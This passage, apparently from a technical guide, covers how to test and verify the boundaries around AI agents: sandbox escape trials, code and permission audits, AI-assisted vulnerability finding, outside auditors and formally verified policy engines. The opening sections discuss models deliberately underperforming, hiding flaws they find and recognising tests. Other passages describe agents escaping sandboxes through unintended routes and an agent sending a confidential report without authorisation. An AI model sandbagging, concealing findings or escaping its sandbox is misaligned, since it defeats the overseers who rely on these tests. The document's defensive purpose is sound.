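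Finally, a model may deliberately underperform. GPT-5.2's refusals were easy to see in the transcripts, but a model could also pretend to search, or find a flaw and not report it. The prompt in an escape trial tells the agent to escape, which reveals that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered together with findings on whether the model recognises tests.

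A control can catch some of this. The engineer mixes sandboxes that have a deliberate weakness with the real one, without marking which is which. If the agent misses weaknesses that it should be able to find, its failure to escape from the real sandbox is little evidence that the real sandbox is secure. This is like mutation testing, but with a flawed sandbox instead of a flawed policy. The SandboxEscapeBench tasks are ready-made controls, but they are public, so a model may recognise them. AISI keeps a private set for its own tests, and an engineer would benefit from making a few private ones too.

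The engineer should also log every read of the secret file on the host, which would reveal an agent that escaped and did not report it. Neither measure would catch a model that exploits the planted weaknesses but deliberately avoids the real one. Using models from several developers reduces this risk, because all of them would have to miss or hide the same flaw.

### Finding real flaws cheaply

These objections don't apply to a trial in which the agent escapes. One confirmed escape proves that a path out exists, whatever the sample size and even if the agent wasn't trying its hardest. Anderson's panel was right that a failed attack proves little, but finding flaws is a good enough reason to run the trials.

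The best example comes from the benchmark's own development, when Marchand and colleagues discovered that agents had escaped by four routes the researchers had not intended. Two used default login credentials left in the virtual machine, and another used a kernel weakness accidentally present in a task about something else. The researchers were security specialists building an environment specifically to study escapes, and they still missed these routes. The agents found them in runs that cost about a dollar, and the researchers closed them by changing the credentials and removing unneeded kernel features.

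They learned of the routes only by reading the transcripts of successful runs, because the secret string is the same whichever route the agent took. An engineer who only counts successes could fix the weakness they expected and leave open the one the agent used.

As models improve, earlier clean results become obsolete, but trials also become more thorough. A developer can test its own sandboxes with a new model before releasing it. Anthropic does this with its pre-release models to find and patch weaknesses in the software that runs its virtual machines. Other companies have to wait for the release, but they can partly make up for this by giving the test agent a larger budget than any working agent will have, along with the configuration files and a description of past flaws.

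After each repair, the count of clean trials should restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different sandbox and the repair may have introduced a new flaw.

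## Auditing the code, the settings and the people who can change them

An agent that fails to escape from a sandbox may have missed a way out. An audit can reveal faults that no agent or test has triggered, such as a tool that skips the permission check or a former contractor who can still edit the policy.

### Carrying out the audit

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with a command shell, a tool for its issue tracker and a managed policy file. The auditor first lists every way the agent can affect anything outside its own conversation. A general checklist is a better guide for this than the harness's list of tools, because a shell can do most of what the other tools do and much more. A checklist also helps because reviewers who miss a flaw can often find it once told what kind to look for.

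Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, compiled a list that suits this purpose. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from research papers, matched each to the permissions that Android phones would require for it, and adapted the result to desktop computers. This gave 18 capabilities:

| Area | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, list or stop processes |
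| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to it |

An agent that can make outgoing connections could use them to read a web page or to pay an invoice, so the auditor also has to list what each of the agent's credentials allows at each remote service.

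For every entry, the auditor then looks for the enforcement point. It is best to start from the operation itself, such as the function that writes a file, and work backwards through all the code that calls it, because an auditor who starts from the model's request will mostly follow the routes the designers had in mind. Any route without a check breaks complete mediation. Where there is a check, the auditor confirms that it examines the same object that the operation will act on. Leong's old verifier would have failed this test because it compared the text of a path without following symbolic links.

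The list of those who can write to the system layer includes programs as well as people: device-management software, the update mechanism, the build server and any helper that computes settings. It also includes anyone who can grant access, because someone who can add members to the administrators' group can in effect edit the policy. For each entry, the auditor adds whoever can control it, continues until no new names appear, and then checks whether the agent is on the list. Suppose the company stores its managed policy in a code repository and a script deploys each approved change. If the agent has an account that can approve changes there, it can rewrite its own limits without touching a protected file on its own machine.

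The auditor next compares the documented policy with the policy in effect, checking that a rule enforces each documented restriction and that each permission in force has a documented reason. The auditor should take the policy in effect from the running harness, not from the administrator's file.

Finally, the auditor checks what happens when each setting is left unset, and when each service that the boundary relies on is slow, is unreachable or returns nonsense. The answers are usually in the error-handling code, which ordinary use rarely runs.

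An audit of this imaginary company might produce these findings:

| Finding | How the auditor found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The issue-tracker tool saves attachments without calling the permission check | Traced file writes back to their callers | Send these writes through the check |
| Forty engineers and the agent can approve policy changes, but the documentation names three administrators | Listed everyone with write access | Require an administrator's approval |
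| The documentation forbids network access, but the effective policy allows a package service | Compared the two policies | Remove the exception, or document it and audit the service |
| The harness starts without managed rules if the policy server takes over five seconds to reply | Read the error-handling code | Refuse to start |

A good test suite might have caught the attachment problem or the slow server. It would probably miss the mistake of giving the forty engineers access to the software, because the software is working as designed.

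### What static analysis adds

A large harness may open files or start processes in hundreds of places in its code. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, so they can search all of these places.

In data-flow tracing, the engineer marks the sources of untrusted data, such as the arguments in a model's tool request, and the sinks, which are functions that could do harm with that data. The engineer also marks the checks that make the data safe to use. An analysis tool then follows each value from its source through assignments and function calls, and reports any path to a sink that avoids the checks.

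Auditors can also query the code for unguarded calls. The analysis tool maps which functions call which, then looks for any route to a sensitive function that skips the permission check. This would catch an agent tool that always deletes the same folder without a permission check. Data-flow tracing would miss it because nothing the model wrote is passed to the delete function.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a particular path can occur, so the tools have to approximate, and this produces false alarms. Suppose a harness skips the permission check in read-only mode, and a later line writes to a file only when read-only mode is off. No run can both skip the check and write to the file, but a tool that treats the two conditions as unrelated will still report an unchecked write.

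The tool can miss problems for several reasons. It checks only the sinks on its list. When a program chooses a function while running, the tool may fail to follow the call, which is a particular problem for agent harnesses because they often look up tools by name. It can detect that the harness starts a shell, but not what the shell will do with a command the model hasn't written yet. And a query that finds a check doesn't show that the check is correct.

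*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) measured both kinds of error in SkillTriage, a tool the researchers built to screen skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. Of 159 places in Python code that the tool's early rules had flagged, 104 were real flaws, so about a third were false alarms. A later stage of screening kept 103 of the 104 real flaws.

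To estimate how many vulnerable skills SkillTriage had missed, they searched the 15,320 skills it had excluded, using extra rules for variants of the dangerous calls. The estimate was about 39, which gives a recall (the share of real flaws the tool found) of about 89%. An auditor can use this method by checking a sample of the code a tool has passed as well as the code it has flagged.

The researchers also tried replacing manual confirmation with a language model. When the model was given only the lines around a suspected flaw, 60.0% of the flaws it reported were real (its precision), and it reported 90.5% of the real flaws (its recall). When it was given the whole function, precision rose to 66.5% but recall fell to 63.5%. The researchers decided to review every flagged case by hand.

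Precision also depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a harness has 2,000 sensitive calls, of which 10 are unguarded, and a tool flags 90% of the unguarded calls and 5% of the others. It will report 9 real flaws and about 100 false alarms, a precision of 8%. If the engineers repair those 9 and run the same tool again, fewer than 1% of its reports will be real. People may then stop reading the reports and leave flaws unfixed even when the tool detects them.

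Language models can also search code for flaws. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared language-model detectors with traditional analysers on real projects. The traditional analysers often gave far more warnings, most of them false, but the language-model detectors also had high rates of false reports.

Different methods also miss different bugs. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) tested symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each path. To make this practical for eleven web applications, an AI agent wrote simplified models of the databases and other services around the code. Symbolic execution then found 221 bugs that the researchers could reproduce. When asked to find bugs directly, the agent's AI model found 1,824 but missed a third of the 221, mostly ones that depended on unusual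 inputs. An auditor with the resources for both methods should use both, since a boundary is likely to fail on unusual inputs.

### Deriving permissions from source code

To compare documented and effective permissions, the auditor needs a statement of what each component should be able to do. MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents, usually lack such a statement. Many run with all the permissions of the user who started them.

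AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, uses AI to write the missing statement of which capabilities a server needs. GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, each listing the capabilities and the reason for each one. GPT-5 then combines the drafts into one manifest. The software rejects any capability outside its vocabulary of 18.

The manifest lists general permissions, such as reading files, and the user chooses the specific folder when the server starts. AgentBound runs the server in a container that begins with no privileges and adds only the permissions that both the manifest and the user allow. Under this intersection rule, neither the server's developer nor the user can widen access alone.

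The researchers took the 300 most popular servers, ranked by GitHub stars, from a directory of about 6,000 and could download 296 of them. Generating two versions of every manifest, each with a different vocabulary, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' maintainers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes and confirmed that the vocabulary covered every capability their servers needed. Enforcement added only 0.6 milliseconds on average.

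The accuracy figure depends on which maintainers answered, and it covers popular servers, which may have cleaner code than most. Even so, nearly one manifest in five needed a correction. An auditor with limited time should look mainly for capabilities to remove. Somebody will notice if a manifest omits a capability, because the server stops working, but an unneeded capability gives the agent too much access without breaking anything.

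A manifest derived from code also describes what the code does, which may not be what it should do. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a malicious server that poses as a Google Maps tool but sends its requests to another address. Its manifest would list outgoing connections, as a legitimate map tool's would. The protection comes from the exact address that the user approves, so the auditor has to check that address too.

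An audit of AgentBound's own enforcement would find that its container installs the server's package before closing the network, so any code that runs during installation has open access. It would also find that AgentBound translates each approved site name into numeric addresses for its firewall, which can let through unrelated sites that share an address. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that access control cannot prevent misuse that stays within the policy. For example, a server with permission to write to a project can still fill it with bad code.

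### How much reviewers find

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to look for flaws in a web application whose weaknesses the researchers already knew. No reviewer found them all, and more experience did not reliably help.

Two reviewers working separately will find more flaws than one, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found. If the second reviewer's 10 findings are also half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the two have found 16, so about 4 are left. The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are hard for anyone to find, and both reviewers will miss them.

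Such flaws can last for decades. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Experts had examined the code for years without finding it, as with the old flaw in FFmpeg. Anthropic's list of published findings also includes flaws in runc, which starts containers for Docker and similar software, and in Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines. Both programs can be part of the trusted base of a sandboxed agent, and an audit of the harness alone would have missed these flaws.

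Early accounts of these successes left out the false alarms. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, objected that the public didn't know how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. Some figures are now available, but they differ widely.

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. The reviewed flaws were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes severe ones. "Confirmed" also includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's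 infrastructure, used Mythos Preview on its own systems and found 2,000 bugs. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, according to Anthropic.

The result was much less impressive for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code reported five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. They classed the other three as false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

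The model did not necessarily perform worse on curl. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, so few easy flaws remained. The standards for counting bugs also differed. An outside firm might have counted some of the three documented shortcomings as real bugs that the maintainers would not fix. Curl's stricter standard is more useful for a capability boundary, provided the specification defines which behaviour is acceptable.

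The choice of model also matters. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested freely available models on a local server and found many false positives and very low accuracy. An auditor's statement that they "used AI" is of little use to readers unless it also names the model and explains how the team checked its findings.

Curl's developer reports that AI reviewers can notice when code does not do what the comment beside it describes, and can check configurations that the project has no other way to analyse. An auditor could use the first ability by giving an AI reviewer the administrator's documentation along with the merge code and asking for every disagreement between the two.

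*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a way for an organisation to test how well an AI reviewer finds flaws in the organisation's code. The organisation collects flaws it has confirmed from outside reports, penetration tests and its own staff. For each flaw, the reviewer checks the code from just before and just after the repair. It should report the flaw in the earlier version but not in the later one, so the test gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. For open-source code, the organisation should use flaws repaired after the model's training ended, because the answers may otherwise be in its training data.

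### Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

An organisation can audit itself, but it has an interest in the result. In 2026 the largest AI developers began to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September President Trump and technology executives agreed to a voluntary accord that included independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

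SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then they are also to announce how they will introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a December Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027.

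The controls sound much like capability boundaries, but an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Monitoring "model safety" may leave out the harness, the software around the model that contains most of a capability boundary. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of this software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

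METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has the deepest access at Anthropic announced so far. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

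Those redactions can be extensive. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it did so. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it.

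Another difficulty is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic directly funds the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's update also says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. The company plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

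An unpaid evaluator can still lack independence. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed the social ties. The point about authority matters most for a boundary audit, because an auditor who finds an open network needs someone to close it even if that delays a product.

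An auditor's independence matters less when other people can repeat the work. Two auditors with the same code should agree on whether a file write passes through the permission check. Deciding whether a company's overall risk is low takes much more judgement, so readers have more reason to ask who paid for the answer. A company that can't publish its code could still let a second auditor, chosen by someone else, repeat part of the first one's work.

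### What an auditor's signature certifies

Auditors who sign a report certify that they examined a particular version of a system, with the stated access and methods, and reached the conclusions in the report. The signature's value depends on how specific those conclusions are.

The claim "In version 4.2, all 214 calls that write files pass through the permission check" is strong because another auditor can repeat the search and could prove it wrong. "We found no way around the boundary" is weaker, and it means little unless the report lists the hours spent, the tools used and the parts of the system left out. The company could also plant ten flaws in a copy of the code, as in mutation testing, and the report could state how many the auditors found. Readers could then judge how much confidence to place in the absence of other findings.

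METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but adds that the models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review covers only one category of risk on one date, so it is not evidence that Claude Code's sandbox is secure. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

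The signature does not transfer responsibility either. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", and notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until then, the company and the auditor have to agree the terms themselves. For a capability boundary, the contract should at least give the auditor the source code, the effective policy from a running system and a list of everyone who can change either. It should also let the auditor disclose publicly if any of these was refused.

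## Proving properties of the permission policy

Each test of the merge rule checks one user layer, but a proof can cover all of them because the rule is simple enough to write as a logical formula. The engineer uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a counterexample, which is a user layer U and a request r such that the effective policy E(M, U) permits r but the administrator's layer M alone does not. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such pair exists for any request the formula can describe.

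### The merge example as a formula

In the five-action example, M may allow a request r (aM) or deny it (dM), and U may allow it (aU) or deny it (dU). With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", M alone permits r when

P = aM ∧ ¬dM

and the denials-win rule permits it when

E = (aM ∨ aU) ∧ ¬dM ∧ ¬dU.

A counterexample to the weak property is a request that M denies and the merged policy permits, so it must satisfy E ∧ dM. But E contains ¬dM, so dM would have to be both true and false. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the weak property.

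For the strong property, the query is E ∧ ¬P. M's rules make aM true only for read and test and dM true only for network, and nothing restricts U. The solver can now return r = write, with aU true and dU false. This means that a user layer that allows writing breaks the property, as does one that allows deleting.

| Merge rule | When the merged policy permits r | Weak property | Strong property |
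|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer wins | aU ∨ (P ∧ ¬dU) | Counterexample: network | Counterexample: write |
| Denials win | (aM ∨ aU) ∧ ¬dM ∧ ¬dU | Proved | Counterexample: write |
| U can only remove permissions | P ∧ ¬dU | Proved | Proved |

In the last row, the strong query is P ∧ ¬dU ∧ ¬P, which contradicts itself.

The length of the formulas doesn't depend on the number of actions, because each formula covers one request at a time. The three proofs in the table hold for every M because they don't use its particular rules.

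These proofs apply only to the formula. It describes requests that name an action, so it does not cover a test script that deletes files once it is running. A coding mistake that lets a user's exact allowance override an administrator's wildcard denial would not appear in the formula either, because dM covers both exact and wildcard denials.

### Wildcards and strings

Most real rules name paths as well as actions. Suppose M allows writes to paths that match `src/*`, where the asterisk stands for any run of characters, and a user's file allows writes to `src*`, without the slash. The engineer checks whether the user's file allows any writes that M doesn't by looking for a path that matches `src*` but not `src/*`.

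The solver cannot list every path, so it needs a theory of strings, which is a set of built-in methods for reasoning about prefixes, suffixes and other parts of a text. The query becomes "the path begins with src and does not begin with src/", and src-private/keys satisfies it. Solvers that combine logic with such theories are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories". The engineer needs the theory of strings to compare particular policies, but not for the proofs about the merge rule, because P contradicts ¬P whatever patterns P contains.

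*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how Zelkova, Amazon's policy-checking tool, translates the patterns. Zelkova translates ab\*bc as "begins with ab and ends with bc", but explicitly excludes abc, which meets both conditions by using its one b twice and does not match the pattern. Prefixes and suffixes alone cannot express a pattern such as a\*b\*c\*d, where the b has to come before the c, so Zelkova switches to regular expressions, a richer notation for patterns.

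With these wildcards the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. Solvers can also fail on questions that look easy. Two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any text matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. None does, because the first pattern requires everything the second does, plus one more b. Amazon wrote an extension to Z3 that handles such cases by turning each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text one character at a time. In a sample of a million checks with a satisfying answer, the extension was the fastest solver in only 525, though that still adds up to many cases at millions of checks a day.

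Zelkova runs its solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. If they run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown". An engineer who uses such a check to approve policy changes should treat "unknown" as a failure.

A solver also analyzes only the text of a path. The path src/../secrets begins with src/ but leads out of that folder, so the harness has to resolve the path to its real location before it applies the rule.

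### Zelkova and the AWS policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets customers control access through policies made of allow and deny statements. A deny statement overrides any allow statement, and AWS refuses any request that no statement allows. Zelkova turns each policy into a formula with the same structure as the one in the merge example and checks whether one policy is at most as permissive as another.

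Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course folder. One policy lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. A second lets everybody read the whole folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy permits everything the first does. The reverse is false. The second policy mistakenly restricts only students, so a stranger can read the answers, or the class roster if it is in the folder.

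Customers can state a requirement as another policy. To require that files be read only from the university's network, an administrator writes a policy that allows reads from that network and every other action from anywhere. The policy being checked meets the requirement if it allows nothing that this one doesn't. The strong property has the same form, and it holds if the effective policy allows nothing that M doesn't.

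Some of the mistakes Zelkova catches are hard to see. One policy for a message queue lets anyone write to the queue, even though its condition seems to accept messages only from a named source. The condition's operator checks the source only if the request gives one, so a request without a source passes.

By 2018 AWS services were calling Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of a sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. Amazon used it to build a feature that stops customers from accidentally making their storage public, according to SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a talk abstract on a security research site. Amazon also built IAM Access Analyzer on Zelkova, according to SoS-VO's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020). Access Analyzer turns a policy into a short summary of who has access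 to what.

### Why separate checks of each policy are not enough

Zelkova's original analysis covered one policy at a time, but several policies often apply to the same request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why the results for each policy can't simply be combined.

Suppose a role called Ace, in account 111, asks to read a photo that belongs to account 222. Ace's own policy allows it. If the photo store has no policy, AWS refuses. If the store's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, AWS permits the read, because the account's administrator has passed that access on to Ace. But checking each side separately gives the same two answers in both cases: Ace's policy allows the request, and the store's side does not, because no policy there names Ace. No formula that combines only those two answers can give the right decision both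 times.

The new model also checks whether the store's policy would allow the request if it came from account 111. Checking an agent's settings files one by one risks the same error, so the proof has to cover the merged settings.

Amazon's engine handles about a billion decisions a second, and Barnett and colleagues judged its optimised code too hard to translate directly into formulas. They wrote a separate model and compared it with the engine on about 1,500 cases, chosen to cover every combination of policy types and of the answers each policy could give. The two agreed on every case. A third program, written from AWS's public documentation, missed two unusual cases, and Amazon corrected the documentation. The evidence that the formula matches the running engine therefore comes from tests, which assumed that Zelkova's model of single policies was correct.

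The combined analysis completes 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses it before changing organisation-wide limits, to check that the change won't allow forbidden access or remove a permission an application needs.

### Cedar

Amazon designed its open-source policy language Cedar so that a solver can analyse every valid policy. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests, and the engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. This is the denials-win rule again, so an organisation that pooled administrators' and users' Cedar policies would get the weak property but not the strong one. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, checks tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

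Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* how they kept the analysis reliable. Users and teams can belong to other teams, and without rules for how membership works, a solver may return an impossible counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. A general rule against such loops would remove these false alarms but make the problem undecidable, so the solver might never answer. Cedar's translator instead adds the rule only for the users, teams and other items that the policies being analyzed can refer to, which are finite in number and the only ones that can affect the result.

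The researchers proved by hand that this translation neither misses real differences between policies nor reports false ones. They then rewrote the policies of three sample applications and checked whether each new version was equivalent to the old one, which typically took between about 45 and 135 milliseconds per check. In one application, the rewrite was correct until they added an action that belonged to an existing action, and the solver found the resulting difference.

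Cedar's developers also wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs establish that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", that the engine denies a request when no "permit" applies, and that the order of policies does not affect the decision. The first is the weak property, proved for every possible set of Cedar policies.

The engine that applications run is written in Rust, a widely used programming language. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the project has both a Lean model and a Rust engine because Lean has few libraries and few programmers, and the tools for proving properties of Rust code directly could not yet handle a program of this kind. The Lean model has 1,673 lines and its proofs 5,714, against 15,693 lines of production Rust. A computer checks all the proofs in about three minutes.

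The developers compare the two versions every day on millions of random policies and requests, a method called differential testing. Some parts, such as the parser that reads the policy text, have no model, so the developers test properties of their Rust code directly.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the engine's decisions with the model's | 6 | The two measured the length of a text differently |
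| Comparing the validator with its model | 4 | The Rust version rejected some valid policies |
| Property tests of the parser and formatter | 8 | The formatter dropped comments |
| Property tests of the validator | 3 | The validator ignored part of some type names |

Some of the 21 bugs found by testing were in the model, so the comparison improved both sides.

The validator gets so much attention because Cedar's engine ignores any policy that fails during evaluation, such as one with a misspelt attribute. Ignoring a "permit" is harmless, but ignoring a "forbid" is dangerous because it removes the prohibition. The validator checks policies in advance against a description of the application's data, and the longest of the Lean proofs shows that a policy it accepts will never fail with a type error. Validation is optional, but an organisation that skips it loses much of the benefit of the other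 proofs.

The developers also list nine bugs that random testing missed. No test input exposed the endless loop in the validator, which they found only when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. Testing also missed an error in how the Rust engine decided whether one item belongs to another, a check that many access rules rely on. The Lean proofs could not have caught this error because it was in the Rust code. Other bugs involved malformed policies, which the test generators could not produce.

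### Agent-C and the order of calls

The formulas so far treat each request by itself, but a shop may also need rules about the sequence of its agent's requests. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. For example, a rule can let the agent look up an order only if it has already found the customer by email address and the order belongs to that customer.

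Agent-C checks every call before it runs:

1. The model proposes a call, and Agent-C reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and asks Z3 whether that record could still be part of a run that obeys all the rules.
4. If Z3 finds such a run, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model try again, up to a set number of times.

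Here "satisfiable" is the good result, because it means Z3 has found an acceptable way to continue. If Z3 times out, Agent-C discards the call.

The third step considers possible futures because some rules concern later events. If a rule says an agent must close a file after opening it, the agent hasn't broken the rule while it can still close the file. Agent-C can't make the model do so, and if the model stops too early, Agent-C can only mark the run as ending in error. Schneider described this limit for any monitor that watches and blocks.

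Kamath and colleagues proved by hand that if the record obeys the rules and Agent-C approves a call, the record still obeys them after the call. No computer has checked this proof, and it covers the algorithm, not the program that implements it. It also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. In a real shop, for example, a second system could reassign an order between the check and the call.

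The tests of Agent-C used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. The table gives the results for two commercial models from 2025, first without Agent-C and then with it.

| Model and tasks | Runs that obeyed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
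| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100% figures, so they mainly show that the program works as designed. The second column is more informative, because strict rules could easily have prevented the agent from finishing its work. Part of the gain in that column may come from the scoring, which counted a run that broke a rule as a failure even if the agent did the job. In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

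Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with the open model Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480, or 44%. Commercial models may have to read more tokens under Agent-C, because their providers don't expose the probabilities it uses to rewind a bad call and regenerate only that part. Agent-C has to send them the whole prompt again instead. When the researchers made the smaller Qwen3-8B work this way on the airline tasks, it read about 6,500 tokens per request instead of 3,900.

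### Agenra and permissions that run out

Some permissions can be used only a limited number of times, such as permission to send one email. With these, a policy change that allows more requests, when each is considered on its own, can still stop an agent from finishing its work. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example with two files, A and B. The policy lists a permission to delete B once, then a permission to delete A once. For each request, the monitor uses the first permission that fits and has not run out. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A uses up that permission and then cannot delete B, although it could have deleted both before the change.

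| Deletions attempted | Old policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then B | Both succeed | A succeeds, B fails |
| A, then A again | The second fails | Both succeed |

In the middle row, deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining permission covers only A. The change therefore breaks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. A Zelkova-style comparison of single requests would approve the change as a pure widening.

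Agenra is a policy language with a monitor whose core is written in Lean. To show that a revised policy breaks no existing task, Agenra tries to pair states of the old policy's usage counters with states of the new policy's. The two starting states must be paired. From any paired states, if the old policy's counters allow a call, the new policy's must allow it too, and the states after the call must also be paired. If this holds for every single call, the new policy's counters allow any sequence of calls that the old policy's allow, whatever its length. A Python program proposes the pairing and Lean checks it, so a mistake in the proposal cannot produce a false certificate.

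Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 revisions they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved every task and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, whose developers had raised an agent's message quota from five to ten. Agenra's model did not match Dyad exactly, because Dyad gives back quota when a message fails and the model does not. Checking a revision takes roughly a tenth of a second.

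A certificate means that nothing legitimate has stopped working, but the new policy may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two breaks no task but allows a second email. To check safety, Agenra searches every sequence of calls up to a chosen length in a model of the tools. The Lean proofs cover this search. The search time rises steeply with the length of the sequences. For a small task with six tools, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds.

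The Lean core also makes the live decisions, so its proofs apply to the code that runs, whereas Cedar's proofs apply to a model separate from its engine. The Lean proofs show, among other things, that every approved call has the permissions it needs and that no permission exceeds its quota. They assume that calls arrive one at a time, and they don't cover the tools or the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools. On three small applications, a task of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean core, up to twice as long as with an all-Python version.

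Trials with live agents used an earlier policy. In 20 attacked runs, the open model Qwen sent a confidential report without authorisation 15 times with no guard and never with Agenra. A simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand also stopped all 15. The proofs may matter more when policies change often, which these trials did not test. Neither guard increased the number of attacked tasks Qwen completed, which stayed at 5 of 20.

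### Wrong rules, false data and unguarded paths

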